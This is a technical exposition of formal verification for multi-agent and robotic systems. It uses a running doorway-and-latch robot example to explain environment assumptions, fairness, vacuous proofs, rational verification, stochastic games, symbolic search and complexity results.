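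*On Module Checking and Strategies* (Jamroga and Murano, 2014) shows that the relationship between module checking and alternating-time temporal logic is less simple than researchers commonly believed. They thought the logic made module checking unnecessary. The paper's example is a cash machine that lets customers deposit money, withdraw it or check their balance. The property "on some run, somebody deposits money" is true in ordinary model checking but false in module checking, since the queue may consist of people who never want to make a deposit. The two approaches agree on this property, because in alternating-time temporal logic the machine and the customers can ensure a deposit together, but neither side can do so alone.

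Alternating-time temporal logic and module checking differ in how the environment chooses. In alternating-time temporal logic, a strategy picks one action at a time, and agents may choose new strategies at a nested ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. In module checking, the environment may leave several branches open, and the branches it prunes stay pruned throughout the formula. Jamroga and Murano prove that the standard logic can't express this. Either framework can express "r1 can get through whatever the person does", but more complicated formulas may not carry over unchanged.

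### Who chooses first

If a model splits each step into a move by the system and a move by the environment, the side that moves second has an advantage. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) explains that when a controller is computed automatically from a specification, it is a Mealy machine if the environment moves first and a Moore machine if the system does.

*Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011) shows why the order of moves matters with the specification G(r ↔ g), where the environment sets r and the system sets g. A Mealy machine can meet it by copying r. A Moore machine must set g before the environment sets r, so it can't guarantee a match. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) notes that more specifications are achievable when the system moves second, because it can then base its move on the environment's.

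In the doorway without a latch, both robots start in the left room with the door open, and we can ask whether each of three goals is achievable in one step. The second goal is that r1 ends up in the right room if the door is still open after the step, and in the left room if it is closed.

| Goal after one step | Some a, some e | For all e, some a | Some a, for all e |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 is in the right room | yes | no | no |
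| r1 has crossed if the door is open, and stayed if it is closed | yes | yes | no |
| no robot is jammed | yes | yes | yes |

In the first column, the person cooperates. In the second, the robots see what the person does before they choose, and in the third they choose without knowing what the person does. For the second goal, r1 has to cross if the person leaves the door alone and stay if the person closes it.

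If the modeller lets the person move first and uses a program to find a policy, the program may return "cross unless the person is closing the door in this step". A real robot can't follow this policy, because it has to start its motors before it knows whether the door will close. Modelling the robot as seeing less than it really can is a less dangerous mistake, because any guarantee proved in the model still holds, but the program may fail to find a policy that exists.

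The order doesn't matter when the designer verifies a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, because the system's action p(s) is the same whoever moves first and R covers every legal reply. Kupferman and Vardi also prove that, for properties that must hold on every run, it doesn't matter whether the environment can see the system's internal variables.

When the system and the environment move simultaneously, the system can sometimes do better by choosing at random. Suppose the system wins as soon as its bit matches one that the environment picks independently in the same round. No fixed choice guarantees a match. If the system tosses a fair coin each time, it matches with probability ½ per round, and the probability that it never matches is zero. A proof that must hold for every possible run still cannot show that this policy wins, because the bits never match on some runs.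 In *Concurrent Reachability Games*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (1998) distinguish three degrees of certainty with which a player can win games with simultaneous moves.

Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, criticise the nondeterministic situation calculus for assuming that the agent and the environment take turns. They point out that the environment may act any number of times before the agent can respond. For example, customers can place an order at any time with a robot that serves coffee. Their own model divides the actions between the agent and the environment. The agent proposes actions that its program allows, and the environment decides whether one of these or one of its own happens next.

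### The doorway with a latch

We now give the robots a latch that holds the door open so the person can't close it. Setting the latch takes one step and works only on an open door. If a robot sets the latch in the same step that the person closes the door, the door closes and the latch fails. The latch releases by itself once a robot has crossed. Otherwise the doorway works as it did with eight joint actions, so robots bump if they cross together, and a robot that crosses without the latch can still get jammed.

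The state at the start of the step now determines whether the person can close the door, regardless of what the robots do at the same moment. This makes the agents' options independent of each other again.

Under the policy, r1 sets the latch if the door is open and the latch is off, crosses if the latch is on, and waits if the door is closed. Meanwhile, r2 waits until r1 is in the right room, then follows the same rules.

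A state now consists of two positions, the door and the latch, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 conceivable states. Starting with both robots on the left, the door open and the latch off, the search finds eight:

| State | r1 | r2 | Door | Latch | Robots' action | Next state if the person leaves the door alone | Next state if the person closes or reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | open | off | r1 sets the latch | 2 | 3 |
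| 2 | left | left | open | on | r1 crosses | 4 | impossible |
| 3 | left | left | closed | off | both wait | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | right | left | open | off | r2 sets the latch | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | right | left | open | on | r2 crosses | 7 | impossible |
| 6 | right | left | closed | off | both wait | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | right | right | open | off | both stay | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | right | right | closed | off | both stay | 8 | 7 |

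The last two columns together give the 14 pairs of R. No robot is jammed in any of the eight states, so G ¬jammed is true for every sequence of actions the person might choose. The robots cross only in states 2 and 5, where the latch prevents the person from closing the door. The proof also holds if the person acts more than once per step, because repeated attempts to close the door can't release the latch.

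In the doorway model with four joint actions, G ¬jammed was also true, but only because the modeller had excluded every jam. Here the relation T still contains jams, and the robots avoid them by following the policy. If r1 ignored the latch and crossed in state 1, the checker would return the earlier one-step counterexample. The checker would also find a fault in a robot that set the latch once and then kept trying to cross without checking the latch again. The person could close the door while the robot was setting the latch, reopen it, and then close it on the robot.

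In states 2 and 5, the person's only legal action is to leave the door alone. If a modeller listed only "close" and "reopen" as the person's actions, the person would have no legal action in these states. Without the requirement that the environment has at least one legal action, the robots could then "force" any result from these states.

The proof relies on the latch holding when a person pushes the door and not releasing until the robot is clear of the doorway. Engineers can test both properties.

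The policy doesn't guarantee that r1 arrives. The person can close the door in the first step, which leads to state 3, and then leave it closed forever. The person can also keep reopening the door and closing it in the same step that r1 tries to set the latch, so the system alternates between states 1 and 3.

A different policy wouldn't help, as we can see by computing Force repeatedly. We start with the states in which r1 is in the right room. The first round adds the states in which r1 is on the left and the latch is on, because r1 can cross and nobody can stop it. To reach one of those states when the latch is off, a robot has to set the latch, but the person can close the door in the same step. So the second round adds nothing, and state 1 is not in the set.

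Yet AG EF right₁ is true in ordinary model checking, because r1 still has a run to the right room from each of the first three states. This means that r1 is never permanently stuck, as it would be after a jam, but not that it can get through by its own efforts. Under this policy, the person makes all the remaining choices, and module checking returns "false".

The result would change if setting the latch took precedence over closing the door when both happened at once. State 1 would then always lead to state 2, and r1 would be in the right room after two steps, whatever the person did. The designer can therefore guarantee that r1 arrives from this starting state only if the latch acts faster than the door, or by making an assumption about the person.

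## Assumptions that narrow what the environment may do

Even with the latch, the person can keep r1 in the left room forever. Most liveness properties fail this way if the environment may do anything. To prove that r1 arrives, the designer has to assume something about the person. The assumption can restrict the person's sequence of actions, state what the person wants, or give the probability of each action.

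### A fairness assumption for the doorway

A temporal assumption is a formula A about the environment's behaviour. The model checker checks A → P instead of the property P. This implication is true on every run where A is false, so such runs cannot be counterexamples. A successful proof means that P holds on every run where the environment behaves as assumed.

Since r1 needs an open door, we might assume GF open (the door is open infinitely often). This is too weak, because the person can still close the door every time r1 tries to set the latch. What r1 needs is a step in which the person leaves an open door alone:

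GF(open ∧ X open)

Under this assumption, infinitely many steps begin and end with the door open. The first lets r1 set the latch, and r1 crosses in the next step. Later steps of the same kind let r2 through.

Such conditions are called fairness assumptions. This one lets the person close the door a thousand times and rules out only endless obstruction. The designer could instead assume that nobody ever touches the door, but the proof would then apply to far fewer people.

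*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an algorithm for computing assumptions that are as weak as possible. The algorithm first removes a minimal set of environment moves, then places fairness conditions on some of the remaining ones. A fairness condition on a move means that if a run keeps returning to the state where the move is possible, the environment keeps making it. In the doorway with the latch, two fairness conditions are enough, and no moves need to be removed. One condition is on reopening a closed door, because the person could otherwise leave it closed forever. The other is on leaving the door alone while r1 sets the latch, because the person could otherwise close it at every attempt.

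### A drone that inspects pylons

In *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet verify the decision-making of a drone that visits inspection points around pylons. The drone's policy uses 16 state variables, such as whether the battery is "ok", "low" or "critical". Small state machines compute these variables from inputs such as the battery reading, the altitude, the distance to each inspection point and the operator's commands.

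Only assumptions represent the environment, and they apply to the inputs before the state machines simplify them. The proof therefore also covers the simplification, including the threshold at which a battery counts as low.

Dinh and Holvoet give three example properties: the drone must land only at its landing location, fly only after the operator has given the start signal, and eventually visit all the inspection points. They derived their assumptions partly from knowledge of the application and partly from the model checker's counterexamples. Some assumptions describe physics, for example that the drone changes position only while it is flying and carrying out a movement action. Others describe people's behavior, for example that the operator eventually starts the mission and never aborts it, which they assume in order to prove that the drone visits every point.

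The counterexamples also revealed possible failures that Dinh and Holvoet hadn't thought of when designing the system. But an engineer can make any counterexample disappear by adding an assumption, even if the failure could really happen, so each assumption needs a justification, just as each excluded joint action does.

Distances and battery levels are continuous. If the model represents them with real numbers, it has infinitely many states, and the model checker nuXmv relies on extensions of bounded model checking, which looks for counterexamples up to a certain length and can miss longer ones. Using whole numbers within fixed limits allows a complete search but makes the model less accurate. Dinh and Holvoet tried both versions, and nuXmv verified all the properties in each.

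### Assumptions that no run satisfies

If the assumptions contradict each other, every run breaks at least one of them, and the implication is true whatever the property is. Suppose three engineers each add an assumption about the door: it is open infinitely often, the caretaker closes it at some point, and a closed door stays closed. Any two of these are compatible, but no run satisfies all three. The checker would then prove both that r1 reaches the right room and that r1 never leaves the left room.

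One of the drone's assumptions has this problem, at least as printed. It is meant to express that eventually nothing blocks the drone any more. The formula requires that from some moment on, the drone is always heading for a point, always has points left to visit and always gets closer to the next one. No run satisfies this when distances are whole numbers within fixed limits, because such a distance can't shrink forever. The assumption would therefore imply both that the drone visits all the points and that it never does.

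This may be a misprint for the condition that the drone gets closer *whenever* it is heading for a point and has points left. Even then, a drone in the model with real numbers could halve its remaining distance in every step and never arrive. A search of limited length could miss such a run, which never returns to an earlier state. (The paper prints only some of its assumptions, so another one may exclude this case.)

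A proof that succeeds for such a reason is called vacuous. The standard example, also used in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), is the requirement that every request is eventually acknowledged. A system that never makes a request satisfies it. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect vacuous proofs in 2001, and commercial model checkers now routinely look for them after a successful check. Designers can also run a simple test by asking the checker to prove that the assumptions are false on every run. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions are useless.

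### Robots that pass by breaking the assumption

Even if the assumptions are consistent, a system can satisfy A → P by making A false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players is injured. The coach can keep the promise without winning by injuring one of those players shortly before the end.

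Their technical example is a system that must grant every request in the next step. The system may assume that the environment makes infinitely many requests, but never repeats one before it has been granted. If the system grants nothing, the environment must break one of these assumptions after its first request, either by repeating the ungranted request or by making no more requests. The system then meets its specification without granting anything.

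This also happens in the doorway example. We compare the policy that uses the latch with a reckless one, in which r1 crosses whenever the door is open and r2 always stays. The table shows whether F right₁ ("r1 eventually reaches the right room") follows from each assumption.

| Assumption about the person | r1 uses the latch | r1 crosses whenever the door is open |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
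| GF open | no | yes |
| GF(open ∧ X open) | yes | yes |

The reckless policy does better than the careful one. If the person closes the door on r1, the jammed robot keeps the door from moving, so the door never opens again. Every run with a jam therefore breaks both assumptions, and the checker ignores it. In every other run, r1 gets through in the first step. The test for contradictory assumptions wouldn't detect this problem, because some runs without a jam satisfy the assumptions.

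Checking safety separately, without the fairness assumption, solves the problem here, because G ¬jammed is true with the latch and false for the reckless policy. Bloem and colleagues describe a similar rule in GR(1) synthesis, a widely used method for computing controllers. The system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. This excludes the behaviour in the request example, where each grant is due in the next step. But if the system only has to grant each request *eventually*, it can again grant nothing, because it doesn't break its guarantee at any particular moment.

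### When an assumption fails during operation

The implication also doesn't constrain what the system does after an assumption fails. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If more arrive, the system could serve none of them and still satisfy its specification. They would like a system to meet its guarantees as well as it can in that situation, and to help the environment fulfil the assumptions where possible.

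A system must detect a failed assumption before it can react to it. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a monitor generated automatically from the safety assumptions. At each step, the monitor checks the previous situation, the robot's action and the new situation against every assumption.

In their introductory example, a robot has to get from an assembly area to a loading area without entering the same region as an obstacle. The obstacle stands in the walkway, and the user has assumed that it won't move, so the robot plans to go through the aisle. Before the robot sets off, the obstacle moves into the aisle. The robot then recovers in four steps:

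1. The monitor detects that the assumption has failed and stops the current action.
2. The program weakens the assumption so that it permits the movement just observed.
3. It looks for a strategy that works under the weaker assumption.
4. If there is none, it searches for a new skill, meaning a movement or manipulation that the robot couldn't perform before. Here the new skill is a route through the walkway.

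The researchers tested this on a real robot that carries a cup between two tables. When somebody moved a stone to where the robot was going to put a block, the program took 0.4 seconds to weaken the assumption, 16 seconds to find a new skill and 1.1 seconds to compute a new strategy. The robot then put the block where the stone had been. In a later framework, *INPROVF* (2025), a language model proposes the new skills, and formal methods check whether they make the task achievable.

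Such a repair gives the robot a new guarantee under a weaker assumption. The old guarantee ended when the old assumption failed, and recovery is possible only if no serious harm has happened by then. For example, a monitor for "nobody closes the door on a moving robot" would raise the alarm only after the robot was jammed.

Fairness assumptions are harder to monitor because they are liveness properties, and no finite observation can show that a liveness property has been violated. The designer can replace GF(open ∧ X open) with a version that has a deadline, such as "in any ten consecutive steps, at least one begins and ends with the door open". A monitor can check this version, and the proof then also gives time bounds, with the latch on after at most ten steps and r1 in the right room after at most eleven. However, the new assumption is stronger, and it fails if someone keeps the door closed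 over a long lunch break.

### Assuming that people pursue goals

Writing down everything a driver might do is difficult. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024) argue in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* that it is often easier to identify what people and complex robots are trying to achieve. Rational verification fixes the system's strategy, assumes that the other agents respond rationally in pursuit of these goals, and checks the property only on the runs that could result.

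*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) explains when it is appropriate to treat the environment as an adversary. A hospital lift should reach every requested floor even if a child keeps pressing the same button. The assumption is too strong for a self-driving car, because if the car had to be safe even when all other drivers conspired to kill its passenger, the best strategy would be to keep it in the garage.

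The result depends on what "rational" means. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) studies two definitions from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must also satisfy this condition after every possible history, including those that the agents' strategies would not produce.

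The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not consider agents changing their strategies together. Suppose the door in the doorway example is closed and so heavy that it opens only if two people push it together. Both people want it open, and r1 is waiting to go through. If neither ever pushes, neither could do better by pushing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which r1 never arrives. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative concurrent games*, therefore study agents that can make binding agreements. They use the core, a concept from game theory that excludes any outcome from which a group could benefit by changing its strategies together. Here, the core excludes the outcome in which nobody pushes.

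Rational verification can also produce vacuous proofs. In some games where agents aim to maximise their long-run average reward, no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. The claim that every rational response gives the system what it needs is then true only because there are no rational responses. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* gives an example in which a system always receives a reward of 0 but passes a check that it receives more than 1. The proposed remedy is to consider the responses that are as close to rational as the game allows.

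### One environment with several aims

In *Pareto-Rational Verification*, Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2022) treat the environment as a single agent with several aims. A run is Pareto-optimal if no other run possible under the system's strategy fulfils all the same aims and at least one more. The system passes if its own objective holds on every Pareto-optimal run.

In the doorway, suppose r1 is carrying a parcel for the person, who also wants to keep the room warm. The robots use the latch.

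| The person's aims | Best results for the person | Does r1 arrive on every Pareto-optimal run? |
|---|---|---|
| parcel arrives; door eventually stays closed | (1, 1) | yes |
| parcel arrives; door is closed from the first step on | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | no |
| door eventually stays closed | (1) | no |

In the first row, the person can fulfil both aims by letting r1 through and then closing the door for good. Keeping r1 out would fulfil only one. In the second row, the aims conflict, and closing the door immediately gives one of the two best results. In the third row, the person doesn't care about the parcel.

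The system's strategy also affects which runs are best for the environment. In an example from Bruyère and colleagues, the environment has three aims and can achieve only the first, written (1, 0, 0), on a run that the system loses. With one strategy, no run is better for the environment than this, so the system fails the check. Another strategy allows a run with the result (1, 1, 0), which the system wins. The losing run still exists, but it is no longer Pareto-optimal, so the system passes. Designers can sometimes use this by giving people a better option than getting in the robot's way.

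### Peers with their own specifications

In *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) take the point of view of one agent among several. This agent attributes a temporal formula to each of its peers and another to the world they share. It assumes that each peer uses some strategy that makes the peer's formula true whatever the other agents do, provided the world satisfies its formula. The peers needn't know each other's formulas or the agent's task, so the assumption doesn't require them to be in equilibrium.

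The assumption that the person's strategy makes the formulas true whatever the robots do is much stronger than the assumption that the formulas are true of the run. Suppose r1 ascribes GF(open ∧ X open) to the person. If the person closes the door just as r1 crosses without the latch, the door jams and stays closed forever, so the formula is false. A person whose strategy guarantees the formula would therefore never close an open door while a robot might be crossing it without the latch. If r1 could rely on this, it wouldn't need the latch. The plain implication also lets the reckless r1 pass, but only by disregarding the runs with a jam, whereas the stronger assumption is that the person prevents those runs.

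Aminof and colleagues also require that each peer be able to enforce its formula. For example, r1 can't assume that r2 has a strategy that always gets it into the right room, because the person can keep the door closed. No strategy of r2 would meet this assumption, so anything proved from it would be vacuous.

### The goals may be wrong

The designer may be wrong about what people want, which is a weakness of all these methods. In the table with the parcel, the verdict reverses if we change when the person wants the door closed. People may also have goals that nobody wrote down, such as seeing what a robot does when a door closes in front of it.

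Rational verification leaves out people's mistakes, even when it assumes the right goals. For example, it excludes the crash that results when a driver who wants to avoid an accident misjudges a gap. The definitions also assume that the environment responds to the system's actual strategy, as if the designer had announced it in advance, but most passers-by don't know how a robot's program works.

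A wrong assumption about a goal is also harder to detect than a broken temporal assumption. A monitor can record that somebody closed the door, but the same action is compatible with many goals. It therefore seems unwise to base a proof that a robot won't injure anyone on assumed goals. They are more suitable for liveness properties such as r1's arrival, where a wrong assumption causes a delay. The lift and the car show that there is no sharp boundary, since a car on a public road can't be safe against every possible driver.

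### Assigning probabilities

A concurrent stochastic game is a concurrent game structure in which each joint action has a stated probability of leading to each possible next state. Agents may also choose their actions at random. A proof then concerns the probability that a property holds, such as "whatever the environment does, the robots succeed with probability at least 0.9".

*Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two robots have to move an object past a sliding door. In each round, the environment opens either the left or the right side, while each robot pushes the object left or right.

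| The robots push | Left side open | Right side open |
|---|---|---|
| both to the left | the object gets through | nothing happens |
| both to the right | nothing happens | the object gets through |
| in different directions | the object breaks | the object breaks |

If the robots share a coin flip that the environment can't see, they can push together in the direction it indicates, and the object never breaks. As in the earlier bit-matching game, they succeed with probability ½ in each round, so they eventually succeed with probability 1.

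Now suppose that each robot has to toss its own coin and can't tell the other the result. With fair coins, whichever side is open, the object gets through with probability ¼, breaks with probability ½, and otherwise stays where it is for another round. Rounds in which nothing happens only delay the outcome, so the probability of success is

¼ ÷ (¼ + ½) = ⅓.

Biased coins make it worse. If each robot pushes to the left with probability 0.9, the environment can keep the right side open. In each round, the object then gets through with probability 0.01 and breaks with probability 0.18, so the robots succeed only about 5% of the time. Brice and colleagues show that no strategy with separate coins guarantees more than ⅓. (This is for an environment that responds to the robots' strategy. If it had to commit first, the robots could succeed with probability 1, by both always pushing towards a side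 that it sometimes opens.)

According to Brice and colleagues, the leading tool for such games, PRISM-games, treats a team as a single player, which in effect gives its members a shared source of randomness. For two robots without a private link, it would therefore give a probability of 1 when the true value is ⅓. Before relying on such a result, the designer has to check that the real robots can coordinate their random choices.

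Transition probabilities are assumptions too. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) notes that their exact values are often unknown, and lets the modeller give a range for each one. It then calculates what the agents can guarantee under the worst values in those ranges.

Suppose the person in the doorway example closes an open door with probability 0.1 per step unless the latch holds it, and reopens a closed door with probability 0.5. The reckless r1 then arrives with probability 0.9 and gets jammed with probability 0.1. If we know only that the probability of closing is between 0.05 and 0.2, the guaranteed probability of arrival falls to 0.8. With the latch, r1 arrives with probability 1 in either case. It takes 2⅓ steps on average if the probability of closing is 0.1, and 2.75 if it is 0.2.

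r1 arrives with probability 1 whatever the exact probabilities are, as long as in every step the person has at least some fixed positive chance of leaving an open door alone and of reopening a closed one. The run on which the person obstructs r1 forever is still in the model, but it has probability zero.

These calculations assume that the person's choice in each step is independent of what r1 is doing. This assumption fails if the person closes the door because r1 is trying to set the latch, and the average over a week of observations could hide that dependence. If the person closes the door with probability 1 whenever r1 reaches for the latch, r1 never gets through.

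## How the states are searched, and at what cost

The model checker has to cover every state the model can reach, whatever the designer assumes about the person at the door. This can be done on paper for two robots, but the work grows quickly with each robot added.

### State explosion

Suppose n robots use the doorway without the latch, and any two or more that cross in the same step bump and stay where they are. When no robot is jammed, each robot is on the left or the right and the door is open or closed, which gives 2 × 2ⁿ states. When one robot is jammed, the door is closed and each of the others is on the left or the right, which adds n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, for a total of (n + 4) × 2ⁿ⁻¹. At the start, the n robots and the person each have two actions, so there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ joint actions.

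| Robots | Reachable states | Joint actions at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 7,168 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 12,582,912 | 2,097,152 |
| 30 | 18,253,611,008 | 2,147,483,648 |

Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, measured the same kind of growth in a small model of an election. Each voter picks one of two candidates, decides whether to show the vote to a coercer, and then waits to see whether the coercer punishes them. The model has 529 states with two voters, and 6.43 million states and 342 million transitions with five. The program hadn't finished after two hours with six voters, on a server with 991 gigabytes of memory. The published state counts fit the formula 23ⁿ for n voters, so each extra voter multiplies the number of states by 23.

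### Sets of states as formulas

Symbolic model checkers describe whole sets of states with formulas instead of listing states one by one. In the doorway with 30 robots, the short formula "no robot is jammed" covers more than two billion reachable states.

The search then proceeds a set at a time. If Reached(s) describes the states found so far, the states that can follow in one step are

Next(s′) = ∃s ∃a ∃e [Reached(s) ∧ Legal(s, a, e) ∧ T(s, a, e, s′)].

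The same quantifier over e earlier turned T into a relation over states alone. The program now also quantifies over the current state and the robots' actions, because the search needs only the possible next states. It then renames s′ to s, adds the result to Reached and repeats until no new states appear.

For a yes-or-no variable x, ∃x φ means "φ with x true, or φ with x false". Written out like this, a formula can double in length each time a variable is removed, so programs store formulas more compactly, usually as binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a chart that tests the variables in a fixed order and merges identical parts. Two formulas with the same meaning get the same diagram, so it is easy to check whether the search has stopped finding new states. Some diagrams still become enormous, and a bad order of variables can be the cause.

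The intermediate formulas are often much larger than the final one. Early quantification keeps them smaller. T is usually a conjunction of parts, one for each thing that changes, and if a variable occurs in only one part, the program can remove it there before combining the parts:

∃x [A ∧ B(x)] = A ∧ ∃x B(x).

Early quantification helps most when agents interfere little with each other. Suppose the model contains two doorways in different buildings, each with its own person. Each person's action occurs only in the part for one doorway, so the program never has to build a formula that contains both actions. Within a single doorway, the person's action e affects both the door and the robots, so the program cannot remove e from their parts separately. If it did, the person could close the door in one part and leave it alone in the other, and r1 would pass safely through a closing door.

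Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, use the same operations to find out what a coalition can ensure. To find the states from which it can keep the next state inside a set Y, their program

1. removes the other agents' actions from the transition relation with ∃;
2. finds every pair of a state and a coalition action that can lead outside Y;
3. takes all the other pairs, which can't lead outside Y;
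4. removes the coalition's action with ∃, leaving the states in which some action is safe.

The negation in step 3 produces the "for all" over the other agents. In the doorway example, two robots are on the left, the door is open and Y is "no robot is jammed". Step 2 finds the two joint actions in which exactly one robot crosses. The joint actions in which both robots stay or they bump into each other remain, so the starting state is in the result.

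The engineer must again exclude actions with no next state, such as the spare fourth code when two bits encode three actions.

The tool checks ATL\*, which extends alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) by allowing any temporal formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, such as "r1 arrives, and the door is open infinitely often". It translates the formula into an automaton that tracks how much of it the run has fulfilled, then searches pairs of system states and automaton states. In tests on synthetic models and a cybersecurity scenario, the symbolic version was much faster than one that listed the states. Checking finite runs also took substantially less computation than checking infinite ones.

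### Letting a solver find the run

Another approach is to look for one bad run of a fixed length. A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a Boolean formula and either finds values that make it true or reports that there are none. In bounded model checking, the program writes out k steps of the system as a single formula,

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, a₀, e₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, eₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(sₖ),

where Step combines Legal and T. The environment's actions are free variables like all the others, and the solver fills them in. Any solution is a complete counterexample. For the doorway with k = 1, the solver can set r1's action to "cross" and the person's to "close". To check a policy, the engineer replaces each aᵢ with p(sᵢ), which leaves only the person's actions open.

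Such a search can miss longer counterexamples, so *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) allows a third answer, "inconclusive", alongside true and false. Sometimes the bound is large enough to make the search conclusive. With the latch and the earlier policy, every reachable state is at most five steps from the start, so a search up to k = 5 proves that no robot is ever jammed. In larger systems, engineers rarely know in advance how large the bound must be.

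A SAT solver can only answer questions of the form "is there". Asked whether r1 can be in the right room after one step, it says yes and sets the person's action to "leave the door alone". This is only a weak plan. A strong plan needs alternating quantifiers:

∃a₀ ∀e₀ ∃a₁ ∀e₁ … ∃aₖ₋₁ ∀eₖ₋₁ [the goal holds after these actions].

Solvers exist for quantified Boolean formulas of this kind, but the problem is harder in theory than SAT (PSPACE-complete instead of NP-complete). Alternatively, the program can write out every choice the person might make and use an ordinary SAT solver. With two choices per step, 20 steps produce 1,048,576 branches, and the robots may need different actions in each.

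### The cost in theory

Researchers can measure how much computation model checking needs relative to the size of an explicit model, which lists every state and transition, or of a compact description, in which n yes-or-no variables can represent up to 2ⁿ states. He, Mittelmann and colleagues point out in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (2026) that engineers give their tools compact descriptions, so results for explicit models can make the task look much easier than it is.

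| What the program checks | Explicit model | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| one step (Coalition Logic), full view of the state | polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL, full view of the state | polynomial | EXP-complete |
| ATL, limited view and no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |

Any algorithm for an EXP-complete problem takes exponential time in the hardest cases. This is a theorem and doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

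The problem in the last row is harder because an agent with a limited view must act the same way in all the states it can't tell apart. If the agent can see the full state, a program can find the good states a few at a time by computing Force repeatedly. With a limited view, a choice that helps in one state may do harm in another, so the program may have to consider whole strategies at once.

In an explicit model, such a strategy is a table no longer than the model. Finding one is an NP problem, and Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can call an NP solver. If the model is described compactly, the table can be exponentially longer than the description. The program must then call a solver for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be that long, so the complexity class becomes Pᴺᴱˣᴾ.

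He and colleagues thereby correct an earlier result that placed the problem in NEXP itself. One reason to expect a complexity above NEXP is that a formula can also express that a group has *no* strategy, which cannot be proved by finding a strategy.

The complexity depends on what it means for a group to have a strategy. The strategy may have to work only from the actual state, or from every state that the group's members consider possible. For a single step and a compact description, the first version is PSPACE-complete and the second is already Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete.

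Memory can make verification harder still. Mikulski and colleagues note that some variants of ATL with limited views are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every question about them. This happens when agents may use everything they have seen so far. ATL\* with memory and a full view remains decidable, but it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

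### When the order doesn't matter

In models where agents act one at a time, much of the search goes into orderings that make no difference. Suppose ten robots in ten different buildings each take one step. The steps can occur in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 states and all end in the same state. If the property being checked doesn't depend on the intermediate states, the checker can follow a single order, which passes through only 11 states. This technique, called partial-order reduction, works here because the robots' actions commute. Crossing a doorway and closing its door do not commute, so the checker must explore both orders.

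Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk, in *Strategic Abilities of Asynchronous Agents*, study how the method applies to strategic formulas. In their models, agents act one at a time, except in shared events, which require all their participants to act together. They had helped propose this framework, and then found that it gave strange answers even without reduction.

In one example, a conference is being organised during an epidemic. The steering chair either gives up or opens the conference together with the general chair, who cannot refuse. The general chair and the organising chair then have to agree on whether to hold it on site or online. Suppose their strategy is for one to insist on "on site" and the other on "online". If the conference opens, nothing more can happen, so the run is finite. The original definition ignored finite runs, so it counted only the run in which the steering chair gives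 up. It therefore wrongly implied that the general and organising chairs could ensure that the conference never opens.

Jamroga and colleagues fix this by adding a silent step, which changes nothing, wherever the agents' choices can block each other. The run in which the chairs disagree forever is now infinite, so it counts and makes the formula false.

After the repair, other agents can block almost any plan by refusing to take part in shared events, so a group can usually ensure only safety properties. The designer may therefore add an assumption called opponent-reactiveness, which requires agents outside the group to go ahead whenever they can. As with any other assumption about the environment, whether this is reasonable depends on who the opponents are.

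The original fairness condition had a similar fault. It was meant to exclude runs that ignore some agent forever, but it also excluded every run in which the agents get stuck, because some event would have been possible if they had chosen differently. The new condition covers only the events that remain possible under the strategy being checked.

Another problem is who controls a shared event. A voter and a voting machine take part together in "vote for a" and "vote for b". In the original model, every agent had to choose a single event, so the machine could choose "vote for a", and a voter who was obliged to go ahead then had to vote for a. In the repaired model, an agent may choose a *set* of events and let other agents decide which one happens. The machine's only choice at this point is to accept any vote, so the voter decides.

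Jamroga and colleagues prove that partial-order reduction still gives correct results in the repaired models, under some conditions. The formula must not contain X or have one ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ inside another, each agent's strategy may depend only on its own current local state, and the program may skip only certain events.

An event is invisible if it involves nobody in the coalitions being checked and changes none of the facts in the formula. Two events are independent if no agent takes part in both and at least one of them is invisible. In each state, the program selects some of the possible events to explore, always including the silent step if there is one, so that

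- no event that depends on a selected event can happen before one of the selected events does;
- the selected events are either all the possible events or only invisible ones;
- every cycle in the reduced model, apart from silent steps, has a state in which the program selects everything.

The last rule stops the program from postponing an event forever. X is excluded because what is true after exactly one step depends on which event comes first.

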